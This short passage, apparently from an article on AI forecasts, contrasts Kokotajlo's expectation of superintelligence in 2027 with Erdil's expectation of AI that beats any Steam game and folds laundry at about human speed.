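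The forecasts for 2027 will be easier to check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.
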